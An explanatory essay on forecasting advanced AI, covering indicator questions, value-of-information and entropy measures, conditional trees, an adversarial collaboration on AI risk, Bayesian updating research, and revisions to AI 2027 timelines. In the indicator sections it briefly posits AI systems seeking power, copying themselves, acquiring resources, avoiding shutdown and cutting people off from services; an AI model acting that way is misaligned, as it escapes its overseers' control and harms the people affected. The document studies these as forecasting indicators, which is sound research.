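The chain of ten conditions and the AI 2027 model disagree less about AI than their headline forecasts suggest. Lifland's original time-horizon model gave a 90% chance of a superhuman coder by 2039. Even on the generous assumption that such a system would satisfy all three of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's conditions about AI, their seven other conditions would cut the 90% to about 9%. Part of the drop comes from the conditions on robots and chip production, which transformative AGI needs but a superhuman coder doesn't. The rest comes from war, regulation and the other derailments, which Lifland and Jurkovic exclude by assuming no catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption to supply chains.

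Sanders and the AI Futures Project still disagree about how much early advances in AI would speed up the remaining steps. If superhuman coders arrive in 2028, they will have fifteen years to design robots, plan chip factories and cut their own running costs, and most of the research will already be done when they face those years' wars and regulations. The conditional probabilities for robots and chips should then be well above 60% and 46%. Sanders agrees that AI able to do AI research more cheaply than people could speed things up enormously, but he expects the physical world to remain a bottleneck because a robot has to wait for real events to find out whether it did well. The AI Futures Project thinks automated research will get round such bottlenecks much sooner. A faster trend in coding can't settle this disagreement, however well measured, but evidence on how quickly AI systems learn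 tasks that nobody can simulate would help more.

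## Which near-term questions tell us most about a distant one?

An *indicator question* is one that resolves soon and whose answer should change the forecast on a distant question. For example, forecasters may have to wait until 2043 to know whether transformative AI has arrived by then, but by 2030 they will know how quickly robots have learned to do physical work. That can help them forecast transformative AI even if robot progress isn't a step in anyone's calculation. An indicator is worth asking if its answer would change the distant forecast, even if it overlaps with other indicators and together they leave large gaps.

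### Question clusters and issue decomposition

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020), Tetlock and the national security writer Peter Scoblic proposed combining scenario planning with forecasting. Scenario planners describe several possible futures in detail without saying how likely each is. Forecasters give probabilities, but often on questions so narrow that a single answer is little use to a decision-maker. Tetlock and Scoblic suggested starting from the scenarios and writing clusters of short-term questions whose answers would give early signs of which future is coming. *Strategic Foresight* (2021), a slide presentation by Treasurers Roundtable, calls such questions signposts.

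Suppose that in one scenario AI does most office work by 2035, and in another a shortage of electricity holds it back. The two scenarios would probably give different answers to questions such as how many large data centres will get grid connections next year and how many junior accountants firms will hire. No single answer would establish which scenario is right, but several that favour the same scenario should raise its probability relative to the other.

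The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a crowd forecasting programme at the US research organisation RAND, uses a more structured version. Its *Issue Decomposition* (2022) starts with a strategic issue, lists the drivers that influence it, splits these into sub-drivers where necessary, and finds signals that show how each one is trending. If the issue is whether the United States will keep its lead in AI, one driver might be the supply of advanced chips, one sub-driver might be Taiwan's production, and one signal might be the value of Taiwan's chip exports in a given quarter. Forecasters can then answer a question about that signal.

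Once the forecasts are in, the staff recombine them with help from managers, data analysts and subject specialists. The result may be a dashboard, a summary report or an index. None of these is a probability, so they can show which way an issue is trending but not how far anyone's forecast on it should move. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman partly address this in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* by filtering the questions for "value of information", or how much the answer is expected to change a forecast.

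### Measuring what an indicator is worth

Suppose a forecaster gives advanced AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040. An indicator has a 40% chance of coming true by 2028, and would raise the forecast to 45% if it did. Its failure must then lower the forecast, because today's figure has to equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is:

0.30 = 0.40 × 0.45 + 0.60 × 0.20.

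The forecast therefore has a 40% chance of rising by 15 points and a 60% chance of falling by 10, and the expected movement is

0.40 × 15 + 0.60 × 10 = 12 points.

Someone who says that success would make them more confident, but that failure would leave them where they were, is contradicting themselves.

Dramatic events usually make poor indicators because they probably won't happen, and forecasters learn little when they don't. If an event would raise a forecast from 30% to 90% but has only a 1% chance of happening, the expected size of the change in the forecast is 1.2 percentage points.

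The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock co-founded, uses a related measure based on entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a probability *p*, entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is zero at 0% and 100% and greatest at 50%. An indicator's score is the share of this uncertainty that its answer is expected to remove. In the example, that is

[H(0.30) − 0.40 × H(0.45) − 0.60 × H(0.20)] / H(0.30) ≈ 5.8%.

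A question that revealed the distant answer would score 100% on this scale, but scores look small even for useful indicators. The same indicator would move the forecast by an expected 12 points, which is 29% of the 42 points expected from learning the answer. It would lower the forecaster's expected Brier score (0–1 version) from 0.21 to 0.195.

### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find better indicators by asking experts for them. Their distant question was whether AI would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each and promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

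Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction. They then brainstormed events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, and would greatly raise that probability. They picked the best one, made it more specific, and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened. They repeated this for later dates, typically 2050 and 2070, assuming each time that the earlier events had happened. The result is a *conditional tree*, a diagram that branches at each event and ends in a probability for the distant question. A separate team turned the ideas into 75 questions with resolution criteria.

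Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question in a first round, then about 20 minutes on each question that advanced. Eleven experts worried about AI each rated a few of the questions. On average, the superforecasters gave extinction a 0.25% chance, and the experts gave it 17%. For some of the questions, the table shows the average share of uncertainty that each group expected the answer to remove. The last two questions in the table come from forecasting platforms. "Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend.

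| Indicator | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems cut many people off from their money, voting, travel or the internet | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
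| No AI system is both generally capable and apparently aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI passes the Turing test in a long-running public bet | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI outscores graduate students in a broad test | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

These rankings are fragile, and no difference between two individual questions was statistically significant. One superforecaster accounts for most of the 3.55% in the first row. They gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That answer scored 25% of the maximum, while the other seven superforecasters averaged about 0.5%. The expected movement from the same answer is only a tenth of a percentage point. The entropy measure gives a lot of weight to large proportional changes in tiny probabilities, so the choice of measure matters much more for extinction than for a forecast that starts at 30%.

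McCaslin and colleagues also had the superforecasters rate ten popular AI questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. Without the one extreme answer about AI cutting people off, the ninefold advantage would fall to roughly sixfold.

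The comparison gave the interview questions an advantage, because most of them had already been selected for informativeness, partly on the ratings of the same superforecasters. The researchers chose the platform questions by how many people were forecasting them. People forecast on questions they find interesting, and a question about whether a language model will beat a grandmaster at chess can be interesting without bearing on extinction at all. The result is good evidence that popularity is a poor guide to informativeness, but weaker evidence that hour-long interviews are needed to do better, since nobody searched the platforms' hundreds of other AI questions for the most informative ones.

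Questions that resolve sooner may also tell us less about the distant one. The experts expected the later questions to remove 5.9% of their uncertainty on average, compared with 0.63% for the 2030 questions. The superforecasters saw hardly any difference between the two groups.

### The adversarial collaboration

Researchers can also use indicators to find out why people disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people sceptical of catastrophic risk from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts concerned about it. Over eight weeks in 2023, the participants read, debated online and held video calls in which a sceptic and a concerned expert summarised each other's views. Together they looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100. They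 and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the best into 33 questions for quick forecasts and four for longer study.

The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate caused little of this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed this to the public and political response to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

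One of the best indicators was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who trust demonstrations more than theoretical arguments, while its absence would reassure the concerned group, since AI would have advanced for years without showing these abilities. For a typical pair from opposite camps, the answer was expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

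Other indicators were informative mainly to one group. The best ones for the concerned group were about alignment research, and the best for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI systems to gain power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress, which dominate public discussion, were of little use to either group. Both groups would learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030, but those peers would need some other evidence to go on.

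A single near-term question can settle a large disagreement about a distant risk if the two sides disagree only about whether a near-term event will happen. Suppose both sides agreed that the risk was 22% if some event happened by 2030 and zero otherwise, but one gave the event a 90% chance and the other 1%. Their forecasts would be about 20% and 0.2%, and the gap would vanish in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggests, as an explanation for the weak results, that the two sides would already disagree less if such a question existed, but the example shows that this doesn't follow. The researchers didn't find an event like that. The two camps disagreed less about what AI would do by 2030 than about what it would mean for the rest of the century, and a near-term question can settle only the first kind of disagreement by itself.

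Most of the project's questions resolve in 2030, so the main test of the participants' short-range forecasts is still to come. Even if one side's forecasts prove clearly more accurate, that would not settle how much to trust its forecasts for 2100.

### Scoring, loopholes and broken promises

Conditional forecasts are hard to score. Metaculus publishes them in pairs. It gives the example of how likely Alphabet is to decline if Bing reaches 5% of the search market by March 2024, and how likely if it doesn't. Only one of those conditions can come true, so the other forecast can never be scored. The problem grows with the number of indicators. McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters for the risk of extinction under all 16 combinations of yes and no on four indicators. At most one combination will occur, and the forecast for it can't be scored until 2100.

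Researchers can at least check that a forecaster's probabilities are consistent. Many superforecasters at first gave answers implying that the indicator and extinction occurring together was more likely than extinction occurring at all, which is impossible, and the survey prompted them to try again. Consistent probabilities can still be wrong, and there is little evidence on how accurate people's conditional forecasts are.

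An indicator can also come true without the thing it stood for. The Treasurers Roundtable slides contrast "Will I fall in love?" with "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" An outsider could settle only the second question, but a marriage wouldn't establish love, since people also marry for money. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found a similar problem in the METR indicator, whose criteria seemed to range from starting new copies of a program to breaking into secure computing clusters. An AI system that met only the easiest criterion would be much less alarming than the question suggests.

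Loopholes like this reduce an indicator's value. In the example of advanced AI by 2040, suppose a quarter of the cases that should resolve no resolve yes instead, whether or not advanced AI is coming. The chance of a yes then rises from 40% to 55%, a yes justifies a forecast of only 38%, and the expected movement in the forecast drops from 12 points to 9.

People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same answer. If no capable and aligned AI system exists by 2070, the experts would on average be more worried about extinction and the superforecasters less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters assumed such a world would have no advanced AI at all. A forecaster should therefore write down why an indicator matters as well as how far it would move the forecast.

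Finally, the measure rests on what people say they would do, and their answers are unstable. The superforecasters' ratings of the 2030 questions had a correlation of just 0.03 between the one-minute and 20-minute rounds. They all rated the question on deep learning revenue as worthless in the one-minute round, but it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the 20-minute round. Two of them later raised their basic forecasts of extinction, one from 1% to 4.2%, and the group's average rose from 0.25% to 0.94% before any of the indicators had resolved.

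In Tetlock's earlier research, even the foxes revised their forecasts less than their own earlier answers required once outcomes were known. At their rate, someone who said they would raise a forecast by 15 points would raise it by about 9, and at the hedgehogs' rate by about 3. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking their participants again after the 2030 questions have resolved, which would show directly how many revised their forecasts as they had said they would.

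## How often, and how far, should a forecast move?

When an indicator question resolves or other news arrives, a forecaster has to decide whether to change the forecast and by how much. Forecasters could use probability theory to calculate the exact change if they knew how strong the evidence was, but they rarely know that. Researchers have therefore studied what accurate forecasters do in practice and looked for signs that people update their forecasts too much or too little.

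### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the right size for an update. In odds form it is

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the event is coming) / P(evidence if it isn't).

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the news if the event will happen, divided by its probability if it won't. A ratio of 1.5, for example, raises a forecast of 30% to about 39%.

The same evidence moves some forecasts much further than others. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises a forecast of 50% to 60%, but it raises a forecast of 2% only to 3%. A small change in percentage points therefore doesn't always mean the forecaster is reacting weakly.

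A forecast should also change when evidence that might have appeared doesn't. Suppose a piece of news had a 60% chance of appearing if the event was coming and a 40% chance otherwise. If it doesn't appear, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.6, and the forecast should fall from 30% to 22%.

### Frequent updates and small ones

Earlier research on the Good Judgment Project had shown that people who updated often were more accurate. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, measured how far people moved their forecasts as well as how often. They studied 515 forecasters who worked alone, and 481 questions with a median length of 81 days. By their measures, someone who says 25%, then 45%, then 9% has made three forecasts, with an average move of 28 percentage points.

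The average forecaster made 2.0 forecasts per question, an original and one update, and moved by 20 points. These habits were very stable. When the researchers randomly split each person's questions in half, the number of forecasts per question in one half correlated at 0.98 with the number in the other. They could therefore use people's habits on one set of questions to predict their accuracy on another.

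The table splits the forecasters at the median for each habit (1.6 forecasts per question and 19 points per move). The Brier scores use the 0–2 scale, where lower is better.

| Updating habit | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, infrequent moves | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Small, infrequent moves | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large, frequent moves | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
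| Small, frequent moves | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

Forecasters who made small, frequent updates were the most accurate by a wide margin. They were almost perfectly calibrated, but about 85% of their advantage over the worst group came from discrimination.

Both habits still predicted accuracy after the researchers controlled for each person's past scores, but the link shrank to about half its size for frequency and a quarter for the size of moves. (The paper's text prints a minus sign for size in this analysis, which would mean that larger moves were better, but its table shows that they were worse.) An employer with a forecaster's full record would learn only a little more from watching how the person updates. These habits are much more useful when there is no record, because anyone can observe them before any question has resolved.

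After earning the title and joining elite teams, the 175 superforecasters made an average of 5.1 forecasts per question and changed them by an average of 11 points. Smaller changes were as strongly associated with accuracy among superforecasters as among ordinary forecasters. The association between frequent updating and accuracy was about a third weaker than among ordinary forecasters and not statistically significant. A fifth forecast on a question may improve accuracy less than a second does, though a sample of 175 people could also have been too small to detect a real effect.

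Atanasov and colleagues separately counted how often forecasters re-entered the same number. Those who did so often were slightly less accurate than others who changed their forecasts equally often. The study's model predicts a Brier score of 0.37 for someone who repeats the old number 37% of the time, and 0.35 for someone who almost never does. The lower accuracy is puzzling, since a forecaster who checks a question and finds nothing new should leave the forecast alone.

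### What small moves are a sign of

Small moves were mainly a sign that the first forecast had been good, so they don't show that forecasters should move in small steps. People whose moves were one standard deviation larger than average had first forecasts that scored 0.12 standard deviations worse, but their last forecasts were only 0.04 worse. By contrast, people who updated one standard deviation more often than average had first forecasts no better than anyone else's, but their last forecasts were 0.18 standard deviations better.

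Suppose two people forecast an event that isn't going to happen. One starts at 15% and the other at 60%, and both reach 5% after two updates. The first person's moves average 5 points and the second person's average 27.5, because the second had much more to correct. Smaller steps would have left the second person further from the truth.

Forecasters who updated often also differed somewhat from those who updated in small steps. Frequent updaters logged in more, clicked on more news links, knew more about politics and scored higher on open-mindedness. People who made small updates did better on tests of reasoning, but they put in no more visible effort than those who made large ones.

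To check whether people were moving too far, Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with each move made larger or smaller. With moves 30% larger, a forecaster who went from 25% to 45% to 9% would have gone from 25% to 51% to about 4%. Making everyone's moves 20–30% larger would have improved the Brier score of their final forecasts by about 0.3%, while making them smaller would have worsened it by up to 4%. About 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger moves and 25% with smaller ones. Even people who moved in small steps would have improved their scores by 0.7% by taking larger ones.

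These effects are tiny compared with the differences between people. Forecasters who made small moves scored 0.22, about a quarter better than the 0.29 scored by those who made large moves. A manager could therefore improve accuracy by choosing forecasters who make small moves, but not by telling the others to make smaller ones.

The project's randomly assigned training made people's moves about 12% smaller. Trained forecasters also updated about 15% more often, though that difference could have been due to chance. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller moves account for 29% of training's effect on accuracy, with a 95% interval from 9% to 55%. That estimate is tentative because the project did not randomize the size of people's moves. The course taught people to start from base rates and combine several sources, which probably improved their first forecasts and left them less to correct.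 It never told them to move in small steps.

### Why a rational forecast can drift

A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule expects the possible later forecasts to average out to today's, as with indicator questions. If today's forecast were 30% and the forecaster expected later ones to average 35%, there would already be reason to say 35%.

A rational forecast can still move the same way most of the time. Suppose an event has a hazard rate of 5% a year, meaning a 5% chance of happening in each year if it hasn't happened yet. In the middle of 2027, a forecaster would give it about a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2040. If a year then passes without it, the forecast should fall to 47.4%. That small drop is very likely, and a small chance of a jump to 100% balances it:

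0.95 × 47.4% + 0.05 × 100% = 50%.

After five years without the event, the forecast would be down to 35%, and after ten, to 16%. A forecast of 16% at the start would have been a mistake, because the event had even odds of happening. In hindsight, the steady fall might still make the forecaster seem slow to see the obvious.

More generally, if a forecast is *p* and the event has a chance *h* of happening this year, a year without it should lower the forecast to

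(p − h) / (1 − h).

How much a forecast should drop after a year without the event depends on how likely the event was in that year. If a technology is so far from ready that it has a 0.5% chance of arriving this year, a year without it lowers a 50% forecast by only a quarter of a percentage point.

Quiet years also affect forecast dates. With a constant hazard rate of 5% a year, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening is always 13.5 years away, so it moves a year later with each year that passes without the event. A receding date is not in itself a sign of bad reasoning. But someone who expects the hazard rate to rise, as many people do for advanced AI, should move the date later by less than a year each year.

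Deadlines may also explain part of the link between small moves and accuracy. In 73% of the tournament's questions, timing mattered and the status quo held. Anyone who trimmed their forecasts a little each week would have made many small moves on these questions and done well. On the remaining questions, Atanasov and colleagues found a much weaker link that was not statistically significant. Only 165 forecasters had answered enough of those questions, so the evidence is too limited to settle the matter. The researchers also warn that small moves may not indicate skill in fields such as sport or drug trials, where a single event can sharply change the outlook.

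The rule against expected drift limits what people can consistently believe about their own future opinions. Carlsmith points out that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. If a forecast of 1% had a 60% chance of reaching 2%, the average later forecast would be at least 1.2%. So someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance, but thinks they will probably say 2% or more in a few years, should raise the forecast now.

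It takes a long record of forecasts to show that someone updates too slowly. If events happen 75% of the time after a forecaster has just raised their probability to 60%, the forecaster is not raising it enough. A single forecast that climbs steadily from 60% to 90% does not show that the forecaster updates too slowly.

### Testing for too much movement

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) used the absence of expected drift to build a test of forecasts that works even when nobody knows what the right forecast was. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero once the question has resolved. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

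A forecast that starts at 30% has an uncertainty of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Its squared moves should therefore total 0.21 on average by the time the question resolves, however many moves it makes. If it makes only one, it jumps to 100% with a probability of 30% or falls to 0% with a probability of 70%, and

0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.

The proof is short. For a single move from *p* to *p*′, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty simplifies to

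(2p − 1)(p − p′).

Because the forecaster already knows 2*p* − 1, and *p* − *p*′ averages zero, the whole expression also averages zero. Its average is above zero if forecasts tend to move back toward 50%, which is the fault the test detects best.

The equality holds only on average. In the hazard-rate example, the forecast starts at 50%, so its squared moves should total 0.25 on average. With yearly updates, they total only about 0.02 if the event never happens and about 0.48 on average if it does. A single record with little movement therefore shows nothing, though one with a lot of movement can be strong evidence of irrational updating. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecast starting at 50% has at most a 5% chance of its squared moves totalling more than 2.07, which would take at least nine swings of 50 points.

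They applied the test to nearly 600,000 forecasts by 3,408 people in the Good Judgment tournament and found 20% more movement than there should have been. Excess movement was also a lasting trait. Among the more active forecasters, the amount in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with the amount in the second. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) found that people with more excess movement on one set of questions had worse scores on another, with a correlation of 0.30. The raw size of people's moves predicted their scores better, with a correlation of 0.45.

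This result and the simulation in which slightly larger moves would have helped can both be right, because an overconfident first forecast creates excess movement even if the person handles all later news perfectly. Suppose someone says 95% when the right answer is 70%, then moves straight to 0% or 100% when the outcome is known. Their squared movement would average 0.27. If 95% had been right, the average would be about 0.05. The simulation didn't change first forecasts and scored only the last ones, so it couldn't have revealed this problem.

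Atanasov and colleagues found less excess movement among frequent updaters than among infrequent ones, so frequent updating was not the cause of the excess. People who moved in small steps showed almost no excess movement.

People also overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue that this happens because people usually know which way news should move their beliefs but have only a rough idea of how far, so they treat it as closer to average strength than it is.

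In one of their experiments, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning after each made or missed shot. They gave shots in the first quarter about 1.6 times the weight they deserved, and shots in the last quarter less than two thirds of it. The researchers found a similar pattern in betting on about 260,000 sporting events and in 20 years of stock index options. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off, but the excess disappeared or reversed close to the end. For options, the change came about two weeks before expiry. Market prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, so the experiments are cleaner evidence about how people reason.

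### News every day, an outcome decades away

News about a question on AI in 2050 can arrive every day for decades, and nearly all of it will be weak evidence about the outcome. The movement test gives a rough idea of how small the updates should be. The table shows the typical move (strictly, the root mean square) for different intervals between updates, assuming the forecast starts at 30% and information arrives evenly until the question resolves.

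| Time between updates | Question open for 81 days | Question open for 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| A day | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| A week | 13 points | 1.3 points |
| A month | 28 points | 2.6 points |
| A year | – | 9 points |

The superforecasters' average move of 11 points doesn't show how far to move a forecast on a distant question. Moving a 25-year forecast that far every week would be a large overreaction.

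Kwa uses similar arithmetic in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* to argue that forecasts about AI should move often. If a forecast starts at 50% and moves one point at a time, it takes an average of 2,500 moves to reach 0% or 100%. If the question resolves in ten years, that is nearly five moves a week.

A reply in the same discussion describes a case with almost none of these moves. Suppose a 50% risk of catastrophe is spread evenly over the ten years, and nothing gives any warning. The forecast then falls by about a twentieth of a percentage point in the first week and keeps falling slowly unless the catastrophe happens. Both cases satisfy Bayes' rule, so how often a forecast should move depends on how information arrives. Kwa and the critic agreed that a well-informed forecaster would usually get some warning, but they advised against aiming for a one-point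 update every week because that encourages people to fixate on individual news articles.

That advice fits the evidence on weak signals. In the table's 25-year example, a typical day's news has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.02 in either direction. Nobody can reliably tell that from 1.05 by reading a headline, and a forecaster who slightly overweights each day's news will accumulate large errors over a year. Reviewing three months of news together is easier because opposing items can offset each other before the forecaster chooses a number. The typical move would then be nearly 5 points, which a person has some chance of judging.

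Waiting three months to update barely worsens the expected score on such a long question. For a rational forecaster, missing an update raises the expected Brier score (0–1 version) by the average squared size of the move. Being three months out of date on the 25-year question therefore adds about 0.002, while missing half of the information on an 81-day question adds about 0.1. The average tournament forecaster updated only once in roughly three months, which helps explain why more frequent updating was so valuable in the tournament.

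If an indicator question resolves, or a new result undermines an assumption behind the forecast, the forecaster should immediately make the full change that the evidence justifies, even if it is 20 points. People tend to underreact to evidence this strong. They can also underreact to the passage of time, and Augenblick and colleagues cite research showing that investors do. A forecaster can guard against this by recalculating at fixed intervals how much the forecast should fall because the event has not yet happened.

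The movement test can check for overreaction long before a distant question resolves, because it compares movement with the change in uncertainty over any period. Suppose someone's probability of AGI by 2050 goes from 30% to 60%, back to 25%, and then to 55%. The squared moves already total 0.30, more than the 0.21 expected by the time the question resolves, and the person is less certain than at the start. This could happen to a rational person once, but if many of that person's forecasts behave this way, the person is probably overreacting.

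Forecasts of dates are harder to check. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of changes in an expected value could be rational if we know nothing about the forecaster's uncertainty. If someone's expected date for AGI moves from 2040 to 2065 and back, that may be reasonable if they had always thought AGI might take centuries. But if they had given a standard deviation of ten years, the squared changes in their expected date should total about 100 on average by the time AGI arrives, and each of those 25-year swings adds 625. Forecasters can therefore be checked for overreaction only if they publish a range of dates with probabilities rather than a single year.

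## How have forecasters revised their dates for advanced AI?

A few people and panels have forecast the arrival of advanced AI often enough to show how their views change. Most of them moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, later during 2025, and earlier again in 2026. But they often changed the milestone, the model or the people answering at the same time, so two dates from the same source can differ even if nobody changed their mind about AI.

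### The AI Futures Project's dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) sets its scenario in 2027 because that was the team's mode, or single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought advanced AI was as likely as not to arrive, were later. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by a co-author on Astral Codex Ten, reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving AI) moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The post suggests treating the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed.

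Some newspapers later compared the old mode with a new median, which made the team's shift to later dates look larger than it was. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project corrects this and admits that it had not made its old medians prominent. Several newspapers also gave Lifland's dates as Kokotajlo's, because the project's website displayed Lifland's by default.

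The table shows the two forecasters' medians.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| End of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder, if development goes as fast as is technically feasible | November 2027 | January 2030 |
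| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody deliberately slows development much | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Lifland's forecast moved from 2030 for a superhuman coder to 2032 for an automated coder. An automated coder is a slightly lower bar, so the two-year shift understates how much his timeline lengthened. A superhuman AI researcher is a higher bar, reached roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

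### Grading AI 2027 and rescaling the rest

One of the team's methods for revising its dates is to write a detailed scenario, wait, measure how fast the world is moving through it, and stretch or shrink the remainder to match. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), each measurable prediction gets a pace, with 100% meaning on schedule and 50% meaning half as fast. The team averages these and applies the result to the rest of the scenario:

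new date = April 2025 + (months from April 2025 to the scenario's date) / pace.

AI 2027 depicts AI advancing from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. The team estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the advance would occur 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The team then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

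The 65% combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%. AI was also speeding up research much less than the scenario predicted, a gap that came mainly from the team lowering its estimate of the initial speed-up.

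The blog Second Thoughts objected that this research speed-up, at 17% of the predicted level, was the measure that mattered, and that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The team pointed out in reply that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's. Both points are reasonable, and the result depends heavily on the choice of measures. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the team averaged by category to stop them dominating. Using the median of the individual predictions, 84%, would have brought the end of the rescaled period forward by about a year.

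At 65% of the scenario's pace, the superhuman coder it places in March 2027 would arrive in about March 2028, in line with Kokotajlo's median at publication and earlier than Lifland's. The grading therefore can't explain why both men moved their forecasts later during 2025. Changes to their own modelling were probably part of the reason, since they had corrected errors that made the original model's dates too early and then replaced the model. Those were good reasons to revise a forecast, but they were not new evidence about AI progress.

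By August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%. Again, only part of the increase came from faster progress, because the team had also dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, where results had been disappointing.

### Why the dates moved earlier in 2026

In April, the AI Futures Project attributed the earlier dates mainly to faster progress in coding agents. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years. He lowered that to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

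Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much each change mattered. The best measured 80% time horizon that April was about 1.5 hours. With 2,000 working hours in a year and steady doubling, the waits are:

- 66 months to reach three years, doubling every 5.5 months;
- 48 months to reach three years, doubling every 4 months;
- 42 months to reach one year, doubling every 4 months.

So about three quarters of the shortening comes from the faster trend, and a quarter from deciding that the job requires less. The real model is more complicated, and Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half. The trend was faster partly because METR had replaced its set of tasks, and the new set showed quicker growth.

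The team's dates moved only slightly in August, even with the new revenue and coding-uplift yardsticks. That month, all members also began assuming that AI development would go as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, some had allowed for governments slowing it down and others had not. Those who had allowed for a slowdown would now give earlier dates even without new evidence.

The largest revision came on 10 November, just after METR had studied Anthropic from the inside. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main finding was that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred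 from this that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

The team responded by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress that much in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the team's forecasters now think this milestone will probably come in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

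### A panel that answered twice

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its April and May 2026 survey, which asked about AGI. The survey defined AGI as a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

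The panelists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree such a system existed. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047.

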